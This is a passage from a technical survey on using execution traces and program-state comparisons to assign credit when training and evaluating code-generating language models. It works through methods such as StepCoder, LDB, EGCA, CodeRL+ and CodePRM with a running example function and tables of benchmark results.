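Recording the state after every statement quickly produces too much to read, so some tools record it once per basic block. A basic block is a stretch of code with no branch inside, so if its first statement runs, the rest follow in order. `longest_run` has six basic blocks (lines 2 and 3, line 4, line 5, lines 6 and 7, line 9, and line 10). On [1,2,3], it executes nine blocks because the loop repeats, and `best` is 0 after each one.

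Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, use information theory to describe how much a run can add to a test result. If each of the ten lines of longest_run is equally likely to be at fault, identifying the right one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one. Let L be the faulty line, b the test result, y the returned value and τ the trace, and let I(L; o) be the number of bits that an observation o provides about L. Then

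I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

because the trace determines the returned value, which in turn determines the test result. This is only a limit on what a trace could reveal. A model that reads the trace may get much less out of it, especially if the trace is long.

### Ignoring code that did not run

The simplest way to use a run is to record which lines it reached. In StepCoder, Dou and colleagues exclude tokens from the update if no test executed them, reasoning that this code cannot have affected the reward. In one APPS solution they examined, a single input ran only 75 percent of the code. With unexecuted tokens excluded, an untested branch is neither penalized when the program fails nor rewarded when it passes.

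The mask usually has no effect on longest_run, because the input [1,1,2] alone runs every statement. If [1,2,3] were the only test, the mask would exclude lines 6 and 7, protecting the misplaced line 7 as well as the correct line 6.

StepCoder's other component is a curriculum of partly written solutions, which leave more for the policy to write as it improves. Dou and colleagues tested the two parts separately on APPS+:

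| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.7 |
| Mask only | 34.6 |
| Curriculum only | 35.5 |
| Both | 36.1 |

The mask adds 2.9 points to ordinary PPO but only 0.6, or about 11 problems, once the curriculum is in place. It can't help with a program that runs to the end and returns the wrong value, since every line that contributed to the mistake also ran.

*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of information to assign credit instead of blame. Its policy writes browser games, and an automated player clicks through each one. When an action succeeds, the system records which JavaScript functions were active. It ignores failed actions because the cause may be missing code, which leaves no trace. `longest_run` has this kind of problem on `[1,2,3]`, where nothing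 updates `best`.

If A is the page's advantage and d is a function's distance from the innermost active function, each token in that function gets the weight

1 + 0.5 × sign(A) × 0.9^d

On a page with a positive advantage, the innermost function has a weight of 1.5, its caller 1.45, and code outside the recorded functions 1. On a page with a negative advantage, the corresponding weights are 0.5, 0.55 and 1, so code that worked is penalized less. The system then rescales the weights to keep the page's average advantage unchanged.

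Adding this weighting raised the overall score on small games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. On ordinary web pages it barely changed the final accuracy (56.8 to 56.9 percent), although training reached that level in fewer than half as many steps. The games' appearance scores rose as much as their functionality scores, which is odd for a method that tracks function calls. Some of the gain may come from variation between training runs.

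### Showing a model the values

The values in a trace can help with programs that run to completion. LDB, a debugger that Zhong, Wang and Shang (2024), in *Debug like a Human*, built for language models, works as follows:

1. Run the program on a visible test that it fails, and record the variables before and after each basic block.
2. Show the blocks and values to a language model, which judges whether each block does what the task requires and explains any mistake.
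3. Have the model rewrite the program using those judgements, and repeat until the visible tests pass or ten rounds are over.

On `longest_run` with the input `[1,2,3]`, the trace would show `best` starting at 0 and staying there while `cur` is 1. These values are a strong hint, but they do not determine whether line 2, 7 or 10 should change. The model also has to infer what `best` is supposed to mean at each point.

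LDB does not train the model, but its verdicts are effectively step labels, and its experiments show whether real runtime values improve them. The closest comparison is with self-debugging, in which the model explains its program line by line or traces an imagined run. With GPT-3.5, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 73.8 percent to 81.1 with explanations, 80.5 with imagined runs and 82.9 with LDB. LDB thus solved three more problems than explanations did. With StarCoder, a weaker model, LDB solved only one more problem than the model did without debugging.

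Adnan and Kuhn explain why models are unreliable when they simulate a program's execution. A model that simulates each step correctly 98 percent of the time gets through 50 steps without a mistake only 36 percent of the time. With a recorded trace, it can look up the values instead.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the size of the step. GPT-3.5 reached 80.5 percent when it judged individual lines, 82.9 percent with basic blocks and 79.9 percent with whole functions. CodeLlama reached 53.7, 55.5 and 53.7 percent, respectively. Blocks led lines by a small margin of three or four problems, but this agrees with the result from Ye and colleagues, whose policy also learned more from blocks than from lines.

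LDB's verdicts look accurate. On HumanEval, it identified the faulty block in 93.7 percent of cases. However, GPT-4 did the checking, and only on programs that LDB later repaired, so the true figure is probably lower.

### When a trace does not help

A repair loop gives the model extra attempts, and some of those would succeed even without an execution trace. To control for this, Adnan and Kuhn had four Qwen2.5 models write programs and kept those that still returned wrong answers after five rounds of ordinary repair. They then compared further repair attempts, in which the model was given the program annotated with its runtime values, with an equal number of programs written from scratch.

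| Benchmark | Unsolved cases | Solved with a trace | Solved from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 299 | 227 |
| HumanEval | 40 | 21 | 20 |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 22 | 29 |

The trace clearly helped on BigCodeBench, where tasks mostly require using libraries correctly. It did not help on LiveCodeBench's contest problems, even when Adnan and Kuhn counted only the public tests, whose failing inputs the model could see. They attribute this to contest programs failing more often because the algorithm is wrong. The trace of such a program accurately records the wrong algorithm, and no single value in it stands out. They did not label the causes of failure, so this remains a hypothesis.

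Showing more traces did not help either. Showing the trace of every failing test solved 261 of the BigCodeBench cases, compared with 299 when only the first failing test's trace was shown. *TraceCoder* (2026), which also gives runtime values to a group of language model agents, reports a similar limit. It resolves crashes well, but its remaining failures are mostly subtle logical mistakes.

### Comparing the run with a correct one

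LDB relies on a model to judge whether a value is wrong. Comparing the value with one from a reference solution is a firmer test. Programmers have made such comparisons for decades using a technique called relative debugging, which *DUCT* traces to 1994. The programmer specifies by hand which data in the faulty program should match which data in a working version, and at which lines. The debugger runs both programs and reports where the data differ.

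Praphamontripong (2026), in *Faults, Errors, Failures*, distinguishes a fault (a defect in the code), an error (an incorrect state that the fault produces) and a failure (incorrect behaviour that a user could observe). Comparing a program's states with those of a correct program finds the error state, which is the first state that differs. A failure occurs only if the run reaches the fault, the fault corrupts the state, and the corrupted state leads to incorrect output.

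*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) builds this comparison into training. Its method, EGCA, targets programs that are nearly right, where ordinary GRPO penalizes many correct tokens because of one wrong operator.

Before training, a language model reads each problem's reference solution and writes a list of constraints, such as the permitted data structures or the required complexity. These go into the policy's prompt so that its programs resemble the reference. The policy writes 16 programs per problem, and the reward for each is the share of tests passed, or 0 if the program breaks a constraint. The advantage A is that reward minus the group's average. EGCA then sorts the programs, checking the cases in this order:

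| Case | Condition | Share of programs | Tokens that receive the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Does not compile, or crashes | 8% | Those at the reported location |
| Constraint | Breaks a constraint or is built too differently from the reference | 12% | All |
| Correct | Passes every test | 45% | All |
| Logic | Everything else | 35% | Those where the run first departs from the reference |

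EGCA compares a program's syntax tree and control-flow graph (a map of its basic blocks and the jumps between them) with those of the reference. If the similarity scores are below fixed thresholds, EGCA treats the program's structure as too different and puts the program in the constraint case.

For a program in the logic case, EGCA runs both the program and the reference on the first test input that the program fails. It divides the run into blocks, about 12 on average, and records the state after each. If S(k) is the program's state after block k and R(k) is the reference's, the point of divergence is

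k* = the smallest k for which S(k) ≠ R(k)

If that block contains n tokens, each of them gets an advantage of A/n and every other token gets 0. In the correct and constraint cases, each of the program's T tokens gets A/T. The advantages sum to A either way, so the method changes only how the advantage is distributed across tokens.

Suppose longest_run has an advantage of −0.2. Spreading that evenly over its roughly 100 tokens would give each one −0.002. If the run first diverges at `best = 0`, which has about four tokens, EGCA gives each of those four −0.05 and the rest of the program zero.

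### What the debugging model contributes

Kumar and colleagues use a language model to apply the formula because the kth state of one program may not correspond to the kth state of the other. The programs may name their variables differently or run a loop a different number of times. The debugging model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, receives both traces and picks the point of divergence.

EGCA's own example shows why some judgement is necessary. A function should return the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence, but it compares items with `>=` instead of `>`, so it returns 4 instead of 3 for [1,3,3,5]. The faulty and reference runs diverge when the function compares the second 3 with the first. The faulty program then runs the next line, which updates a table entry, and the reference skips it. The variables still match right after the comparison and first differ after the update,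 so comparing values alone would point to the update, even though that line is correct. EGCA attributes the divergence to the comparison, which requires either treating the next statement to run as part of the state, as Praphamontripong does, or relying on the debugging model to trace the update back to the comparison.

### A different state is not yet an error

longest_run shows what can go wrong with the comparison. Let the reference be the same function with line 2 changed to `best = 1 if xs else 0`. On [1,1,2], where the original gives the right answer, the two runs look like this:

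| Lines just run | `best` in longest_run | `best` in the reference | `cur` in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 5 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | returns 2 | returns 2 | |

The states differ from line 2 until line 7 removes the difference. Testers call a right answer from a wrong state strong coincidental correctness, a term defined in *How Detrimental is Coincidental Correctness to Defect Detection?* A check on `best` after line 7 would also find nothing wrong. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) study this problem in real programs in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*. A check can miss a fault because the state is no longer corrupted by the time the check runs.

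But the early state may not be wrong. If the function used the unusual return line `return max(best, cur) if xs else 0`, it would be correct, but the comparison would still report a difference at line 2.

The choice of reference also determines where the program first appears to go wrong on the failing input, `[1,2,3]`. With the reference above, the runs diverge at line 2. With a reference that updates `best` on every pass through the loop (and handles one-item lists separately), they diverge at the end of the first pass. With one that starts from 0 and returns `max(best, cur) if xs else 0`, every state matches until line 10. Each reference makes a different one of the three repairs to `longest_run` look like the only one.

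EGCA avoids part of the problem by comparing states only for programs that fail a test, but a harmless difference can still hide a real fault. For example, a version of longest_run that starts from `best = 0`, ends with the unusual return line, and has `best = cur` on line 7 returns 2 instead of 3 on [1,1,1,2,2]. The fault is on line 7, but the earliest difference from the reference in the table is on line 2, so the formula puts the whole penalty on line 2, which is harmless. A debugging model might skip that difference, but this would replace the formula's result with the model's own assessment of the code, much as in LDB.

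The same difficulty arises with comparison tools for human programmers. *First Infrastructure and Experimentation in Echo-debugging* (2020) compares the paths that two versions of a program take, and suggests asking the developer whether a divergence is normal.

### How well EGCA worked

Kumar and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Dou and colleagues used, on APPS+. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

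| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 78.6 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| StepCoder's mask | 78.7 | 67.0 |
| CodeRL+ | 81.6 | 67.4 |
| EGCA | 82.1 | 68.9 |
| EGCA, random executed block | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| EGCA, last difference | 80.2 | 67.5 |

EGCA's lead over GRPO on HumanEval is about five problems out of 164. Its lead over CodeRL+, which also trains the model to predict values in a run, is less than one problem. Training with EGCA took 18 percent longer than with GRPO.

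The two scores in the StepCoder row exactly match those that Dou and colleagues published for their full method, which includes the curriculum, so the scores probably come from that paper and not from a new run with the mask alone.

The last two rows are the best evidence that location matters. Concentrating the update on a random block is hardly better than spreading it evenly, so concentration alone does not explain the benefit. Targeting the earliest difference solved about four more HumanEval problems than targeting a random block and three more than targeting the last difference. These gains are small, and Kumar and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across training runs. They also give no scores on APPS+ test problems, which are longer than those in HumanEval and MBPP and would be a harder test of aligning two runs.

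The comparison with GRPO is harder to interpret because EGCA's prompts contained constraints from the reference solution and the baselines' prompts did not. The paper's version of EGCA without localization has the same two scores as plain GRPO. Either the constraints made no difference, or the two entries are the same run and the effect of the constraints is unknown.

Kumar and colleagues argue that the policy is not simply learning from a stronger model. They replaced the debugging model with a 1.5-billion-parameter version that solves only 70.7 percent of HumanEval, and the trained policy reached 78.9 percent. But the policy had started at 78.6 percent. With the small debugger, EGCA did no better than plain GRPO on HumanEval and worse on MBPP (66.1 against 67.4). The gains appeared only with debugging models that were better programmers than the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the HumanEval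 score further, to 83.7, but gave a lower MBPP score than the 7B debugger (67.8 against 68.9). Training the policy on the teacher model's programs or ratings gave worse results than EGCA, so simple imitation is an unlikely explanation, though finding the divergence may still require a highly skilled teacher.

Because of partial credit, the published formulas can also reinforce a failing program if it scores above its group's average. If the average is 1/2, longest_run, with a reward of 2/3, has an advantage of +1/6. EGCA would put all of that advantage on the point of divergence, and so reinforce `best = 0` about 25 times as strongly as ordinary GRPO would. Kumar and colleagues discuss only negative advantages, but the formulas don't exclude positive ones. Limiting localization to programs with a negative advantage would be an easy fix.

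Nor does EGCA help when every program in a group gets the same reward, since it only redistributes advantages that are then all 0.

### Other algorithms, long runs and threads

A correct program need not resemble the reference. In Python, longest_run could group equal neighbours with a library function and return the size of the largest group, with no loop counter and no `best`, so there would be no matching states to compare. If the constraints required a single loop with a counter, this correct program would get a reward of 0, and training would make the model less likely to write it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge the risk, say such cases are rare in their data, and suggest skipping the constraints for programs that pass every test. Comparing with several reference solutions and using the closest would also help, but many problems do not have even one.

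LDB can miss errors in long runs. When a run passes through more than ten basic blocks, LDB shows the model only the first five and last five, so a value that goes wrong in the middle may never appear. On a list of 100 items, longest_run passes through 300 blocks. An ordinary program can easily compare 300 pairs of states, and for large arrays *Support for Debugging Automatically Parallelized Programs* suggests comparing checksums, short numbers computed from all the data. EGCA can compare fewer states because a language model has to read the traces.

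Threads in a concurrent program can finish in a different order each time it runs. The traces of two runs may then differ although nothing is wrong, and the earliest difference may reflect only the timing. Random numbers and clock readings can also cause harmless differences. Kumar and colleagues avoided the issue by running everything in a deterministic sandbox. For parallel code, it would be safer to compare states only at points where all threads have finished a piece of work.

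### Deciding in advance which code is responsible

*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) links failures to parts of a program without using a reference solution. A language model divides the task into subproblems before it writes any code. Each subproblem gets a permanent label and a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs and conditions. As the model writes the code, the system records the single subproblem that each piece belongs to.

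When the finished program fails a check, fixed rules look for the owner of the fault:

1. If the program crashed, find the owner of the code named in the error message.
2. If a subproblem exceeded its own time or memory budget, select it.
3. Otherwise, look for a subproblem whose code a verifier model had rejected, for a reason that fits the failure.
4. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, make no repair.

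The model may then rewrite only the selected part. The system keeps the new version if it does better on the checks and otherwise restores the old one.

If `longest_run` were split as before, with `run_lengths` as a separate helper, the helper's contract would require it to return a list of all the run lengths. On [1,2,3] the program returns 0 without crashing, so only the third rule applies. AuditCoder then finds the fault only if the verifier detected that the helper returns an empty list. In the reported experiments, the verifier assessed the parts by reading their code, and only the complete program was run. Nechnech and colleagues' method runs tests on each function, which gives stronger evidence but requires a reference solution.

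In a test on 200 APPS problems, 52 programs failed at first. AuditCoder selected a part to repair in 44 of them, and 30 of those repairs passed the hidden tests. To check the selections directly, Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder selected a part in 93 of these, and 88 of those selections contained the fault. Random selections would have contained it about a fifth of the time if they were about as large as those in the first test, which covered 22 percent of the subproblems on average.

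Finding the right part did not lead to more repairs. AuditCoder fixed 85 of the 100 planted faults, while two systems that keep no record of ownership, MapCoder and CodeSim, fixed 86 and 87. It also used slightly more tokens per repair. Huang and colleagues use the ownership records to control repairs and help people review code, but have not tried them as a training signal.

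## Training models to predict intermediate program states

EGCA and AuditCoder use program runs to decide which code to change. Runs can also be used to train a model to predict program states. The model reads a program and an input, then predicts the values of variables at chosen points, and an interpreter checks each answer. The reward depends on how accurate these predictions are, and the training does not identify which line caused a failure.

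On [1,2,3], neither pair of neighbours matches, so `longest_run` takes the `else` branch on both passes through the loop:

| Point in the run | `cur` | `best` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 1 | 0 |
| After the first pass | 1 | 0 |
| After the second pass | 1 | 0 |

The function then returns 0. Suppose a model predicts that `cur` is 0 after the first pass but gets the output and the other values right. A reward based only on the output gives the model full marks, while a reward based on the four values inside the loop gives it 3/4.

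### Exact answers to a narrower question

Unlike completion and mutation labels, a state label does not depend on good tests. It needs only a program that runs and an input, and the interpreter's value is correct by definition. As when comparing two runs, programs that use random numbers or the clock are an exception. Language models are much less reliable than the interpreter. In *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o judged predicted states correctly 72.6 percent of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 64.8 percent of the time.

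However, state labels do not indicate whether the program solves the task. `longest_run` returns 0 on [1,2,3], so 0 is the correct prediction, although the problem calls for 1. A model can therefore earn the full reward without noticing the bug. To notice it, the model would have to work out what the function should return.

### Print statements as checkpoints: StepCodeReasoner

StepCodeReasoner uses GPT-4o to insert print statements after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. It forbids prints inside loops because they would make the trace too long. The policy, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, reads the modified program and predicts what each statement will print, with some reasoning before each prediction.

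In `longest_run`, the prints would probably show `best` and `cur` before the loop, both again after it, and the returned value, so the mistake about `cur` after the first pass would go unnoticed. A model that predicted `cur` was still 0 after the loop would get one of the five checkpoints wrong. In the paper's worked examples, the checkpoints are worth one point in total and the final answer is worth another, so this model would get 1.8 out of 2. In one of those examples, an attempt with three of the six checkpoints wrong and the right answer gets 1.48.

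For training, let rᵢ be 1 if the prediction at checkpoint i is right and 0 otherwise. The advantage at that checkpoint is

Aᵢ = Gᵢ + 0.3 × rᵢ × (1 + Fᵢ)

Gᵢ compares rᵢ with the other attempts' results at the same checkpoint, using GRPO's formula. Fᵢ is the share of later checkpoints that the attempt gets right, and is 0 at the last checkpoint. The final answer has its own GRPO advantage.

If every attempt gets a checkpoint right, Gᵢ is 0, but the second term still gives each attempt an advantage of 0.3 to 0.6. If they all get it wrong, both terms are 0. Fᵢ is meant to reward predictions that make later ones possible, but it measures only whether the later ones were right. In the paper's example, the first five values come from five different arguments, so getting one right does not help predict the next.

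The main test was CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions. The table shows results for predicting a function's output. CodeReasoner is an earlier method that rewards only final answers.

| Model | Final answers right (%) | Checkpoints right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75.2 | 51.2 |
| CodeReasoner | 85.6 | 63.5 |
| StepCodeReasoner's training, final reward only | 84.5 | 66.3 |
| StepCodeReasoner | 91.6 | 80.7 |

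Rewarding the checkpoints clearly made the predicted states more accurate. The effect on final answers is less certain, because another table in the paper lists the final-reward version at 88.0 percent instead of 84.5. The paper also reports no benchmark scores for training without Fᵢ, only learning curves in which the full method earned a higher training reward.

StepCodeReasoner's test programs also contained the inserted print statements, and its lead over CodeReasoner depends on them. With the prints, it averaged 91.1 percent on CRUXEval's output and input prediction and 86.5 percent on similar tasks from LiveCodeBench. Without them, it scored 84.8 and 77.0 percent, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0 and 77.7. The prints seem to work partly as a scratchpad that the model still needs after training.

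### Questions about values and the next line: ExecVerify

*ExecVerify* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write short Python programs instead of collecting existing ones. The programs focus on particular built-in methods, with increasingly complex loops and conditions. The system then mutates the inputs, for instance by lengthening a string. It keeps only examples that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct predicts correctly at most three times in ten, which leaves 119,358 examples.

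From each run, the system makes two kinds of question. One asks for a variable's value and type after a statement changes it. The other asks which line runs next after a condition, a loop header or a jump backwards. The policy, which is the same Qwen model, answers up to ten questions per program and also predicts the output. Its reward is

R = 2 × [(1 − α) × output score + α × share of questions answered correctly]

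where the output score is 1 or 0 and α is 0.5. In half of the reinforcement learning examples, the model instead has to find an input that produces a given output, for a reward of 2 or 0.

For `longest_run` on [1,2,3], these rules produce eleven questions, but none about `cur` after line 9, because `cur` is already 1 when that line sets it to 1. The mistaken prediction would therefore get the full reward of 2. On [1,1,2], line 9 changes `cur` from 2 to 1, so the rules could produce a question about that change. If a model predicted that line 6 followed the first comparison on [1,2,3], it would answer one question incorrectly, and with ten questions its reward would be 1.9.

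Tang and colleagues average seven measures of how well a model predicts program execution, four of them from REval, a benchmark that covers the details of a run. The starting model averaged 60.8 percent. Training it to imitate worked predictions, and then with a reward only for predicting outputs and inputs, raised the average to 76.3 percent. Adding the questions raised it to 80.8 percent.

About nine tenths of that last increase came from the two REval tests that most resemble the training questions. Accuracy on the next line rose from 51.4 to 73.0 percent, and on variable states from 67.2 to 74.5 percent. On CRUXEval, accuracy rose by only 2.1 points for output prediction and fell by 3.3 points for input prediction.

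The two kinds of question train different skills. Trained only on next-line questions, the model scored 74.7 percent on predicting the next line and 68.8 percent on predicting states. When it was trained only on value questions, those scores were 54.6 and 75.7 percent. Changing α to 0.25 or 0.75 made almost no difference.

Other work supports asking models which line runs next. Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025), in *CWM*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on execution traces of more than 120 million Python functions, with the variables recorded line by line. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested the model on long sequences of variable swaps and found that it usually failed by producing the wrong next statement. When Rahmani supplied the correct statements, the model tracked the variables with 90 percent accuracy after 128 steps.

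Rahmani also found that 73 percent of the model's wrong predictions on CRUXEval involved strings, which made up only 46 percent of the outputs. This is likely because the model reads text as tokens rather than individual characters. Nearly half of ExecVerify's programs manipulate strings, so some of its reward probably goes to handling characters correctly rather than following a program's logic.

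### Learning from the policy's own failed programs: CodeRL+

StepCodeReasoner and ExecVerify prepare their exercises before reinforcement learning begins. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, make theirs from programs that the policy has just written. When a program runs but fails its tests, the system records the final value of each variable and later asks the policy to predict those values. The reward is

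state reward = variables predicted correctly / variables asked about

The system trains on these exercises alongside ordinary coding problems, which keep the binary test reward. The exercises make up about 40 percent of each batch and cover only simple values, such as numbers and strings. They exclude programs that crash.

For `longest_run` on [1,2,3], the final values are 0 for `best`, 1 for `cur` and 2 for `i`. The reward depends only on these final values, so a mistake only about the value of `cur` after the first pass doesn't lower the reward. If the model predicts that `cur` ends at 0 and gets the other two values right, the reward is 2/3.

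This lets the model learn from problems it cannot solve. Even if every program in a group fails, each one that runs to the end can become a prediction exercise, with some predictions better than others. However, the exercise only teaches the model what its incorrect program does, not how to write a correct one.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with three reinforcement learning algorithms, again starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The table gives average pass@1 on HumanEval, LeetCode problems and LiveCodeBench. The starting model scored 57.8 percent.

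| Algorithm | Tests only (%) | Tests and state prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.9 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 54.3 | 61.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 56.2 | 63.3 |

With PPO and REINFORCE++, training on tests alone made the model worse, so part of the larger gains from state prediction comes from avoiding that decline. The more informative comparison is with GRPO, where state prediction added 2.8 points even though it left less of each batch for writing programs.

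Jiang and colleagues got worse results when they used a random mix of correct and failed programs, prepared the exercises before training, or asked only about inputs and outputs. The last comparison is direct evidence that asking about variable values helps beyond the practice it gives at predicting outputs.

### Does better prediction lead to better programs?

The premise behind *CWM* is that a model that can predict what code does when it runs should also write better code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B with the same budget, one of them partly on step-by-step descriptions of real program runs. That copy became far better at predicting outputs but no better at writing programs.

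The table lists this result with the others. Each row uses different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row. ExecVerify's prediction scores were measured before its final stage of training on unit tests.

| Comparison | Predicting runs (%) | Writing programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data → with descriptions of runs | 48.5 → 75.5 | 56.7 → 56.8 |
| Starting model → StepCodeReasoner | 75.2 → 91.6 | 63.4 → 64.8 |
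| Output and input rewards → ExecVerify | 76.3 → 80.8 | 54.9 → 57.1 |
| GRPO → CodeRL+ | 66.0 → 85.0 | 60.9 → 63.7 |

Models that improved a lot at prediction improved only slightly, or not at all, at writing programs. Of the three reinforcement learning methods in the table, only StepCodeReasoner has a writing score that involves no training on writing programs. It gained 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about three problems. CodeReasoner, which rewards only final answers, scored slightly below the starting model, so StepCodeReasoner's checkpoints may at least have prevented a loss.

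ExecVerify's row is a fairer test of intermediate questions, because both models had the same kind of preparation and then the same training on unit tests. The improvement was largest on LiveCodeBench, where the share of problems solved rose from 69.5 to 74.5 percent for easy problems and from 14.4 to 18.4 percent for medium ones. HumanEval fell slightly, from 91.5 to 90.9. A model trained only on unit tests averaged 53.9, but it skipped the preparation and so had less training overall.

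CodeRL+ also improved the model's ability to give the correct output from a problem description and an input, without seeing a program. This task is closer to what state labels leave out. The model's accuracy was 53.2 percent, compared with 48.4 percent for GRPO. This suggests that learning to follow code also helps somewhat with understanding what a task requires, although CodeReasoner reached 65.1 percent, with help from data produced by stronger models.

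These gains all come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and may not carry over to larger ones. Maimon and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the 32-billion-parameter CWM to write programs, predict outputs and revise its own code. On one set of contest problems, 57.8 percent of its first attempts were correct, compared with 60.8 percent for a version trained only to write programs. The chance to revise may have lowered the score by making first attempts matter less during training, but there is no sign that learning to predict outputs improved them.

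Earlier studies do not settle whether training on execution traces improves code generation. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained models on real traces and reached about 80 percent accuracy at predicting outputs. The CWM team cites this work as evidence that traces improve code generation, while Rahmani cites it as showing limited gains there.

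Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, report that models trained without traces had the best code-writing scores in seven of nine comparisons, but some of those models had also skipped the study's training on code repair. Adding traces to the repair training had mixed results. On LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-Coder averaged 31.5 percent across five trace formats, compared with 35.7 percent without traces, while Llama averaged 13.2 percent with traces and 8.4 percent without. The study put the traces in the prompt, so it provides weaker evidence about training models to predict them.

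A model can also use prediction to choose among programs it has already written. Maimon and colleagues had a model generate several programs, predict their outputs on the visible tests, and submit the one it expected to pass the most tests. This raised the share of problems solved by 2 to 8 percentage points over a single attempt. Running the programs on those tests worked better, so the method is mainly useful for code that is slow, expensive or impossible to run.

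## Scoring the plan by the code it leads to

State prediction teaches a model what code does, but many wrong programs correctly implement a flawed plan, so no single line is at fault. Suppose a model's plan for longest_run is to count how often each value occurs and return the largest count. On [1,2,1], a correct implementation of this plan returns 2, but the right answer is 1 because no two neighbours are equal.

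Models often reason through a plan in ordinary language before they write code, and several methods score each step of that plan. A step such as "count how often each value occurs" cannot be run, and unlike many steps in a mathematical solution, it contains no intermediate result to check. These methods therefore have a model write programs from the plan and judge the plan by how the programs perform.

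### Averaging over the programs

Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, define the label using a tree. The root is the problem statement, and each branch adds one step to the plan. At various points a model writes a program from the steps so far, and the system runs it on the tests. If n programs descend from a step, and program i passes a share pᵢ of the tests, then

label = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

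This is a completion label with two changes: the prefix is a piece of reasoning, and each program's score is the share of tests it passes.

Suppose the tests for longest_run are [1,1,2], [3,3,3], [1,2,3] and [1,2,1], and a model writes six programs from these plans:

- **A:** Go through the list once, tracking the current run and the longest so far.
  - **A1:** Update the longest whenever the current run grows.
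  - **A2:** Update the longest after every comparison.
- **B:** Count how often each value occurs and return the largest count.

| Step | Shares of tests passed | Label | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 3 of 4 |
| A1 | 0.5, 1 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 |
| A2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 of 2 |

The score of 0.5 belongs to the original `longest_run`, and the other program under A1 starts from `best = 1`. Step B gets the same label as A1, although no faithful implementation of B can be correct. Pass-share rewards therefore have the same weakness when applied to plans. Li and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a step whose programs all pass more than 90 percent of the tests is nearly right, yet a binary label would give it 0. In their experiments, pass-share labels raised the average share of tests passed compared with binary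 labels but left pass@1 about the same.

The label also depends on where the search samples the most programs. If the model wrote ten more perfect programs from A2, the label for A would rise from 0.875 to 0.96 without any change to A.

A plan's score, like other completion labels, also depends on the model that writes the code. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave the same plans to different models to implement. With plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 73 percent of a set of LiveCodeBench problems, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B solved 26 percent. The ranking of planners was more stable. In nine of ten comparisons within groups of models, the same planner was best for every model writing the code. These results are averages over many problems, so they don't show that individual plans keep their rank.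 They do suggest that labels are safer for comparing plans than as absolute measures of quality.

A label based on one program is very noisy, because a careless bug can make a good plan fail. In *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in training. Ordinary GRPO samples one program per plan. Their version samples several, then bases the advantage for the plan's tokens on the average reward and the advantage for each program's tokens on that program's own reward. As with other completion labels, averaging over more programs per plan reduces the noise, but sampling more plans does not.

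In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, sampling four plans with one program each gave a HumanEval score of 56.1 percent. The score was 58.7 percent with four programs for each of the four plans, and 57.8 percent with sixteen plans and one program each. The last two scores differ by less than two problems, but a training step took 93 seconds with four plans and 187 seconds with sixteen. For code, the main benefit of sampling more programs per plan, rather than more plans, was therefore the time saved.

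### A scorer that sees the code and the test results

CodePRM is a model trained to give each step of a plan a numerical score. Li and colleagues used tree search to collect plans and programs for 600 APPS problems, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the step labels. The model takes as input the problem, the plan, a program written from the plan, and the feedback from running that program.

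Each problem's tests are split in half to keep the feedback separate from the grading. The scorer can see results from the public half, while the labels and the final evaluation use the private half.

They first tested the scorer with Best-of-N. GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 plans and programs for each problem, and each scorer picked one. The table gives pass@1 in percent on 100 APPS problems per level, so each percentage point is one problem.

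| Scorer | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 37 | 37 | 21 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 38 | 35 | 17 |
| CodePRM | 54 | 52 | 23 |

The lead is large on the two easier levels but could be due to chance on the hardest. Li and colleagues also trained a PRM without the code or the feedback, as is usual for mathematics, and it chose no better than a random scorer. That PRM also had binary labels, so the comparison changes two things. But the choice of label had little effect on pass@1 in their other experiment, so the missing code and feedback are the more likely cause.

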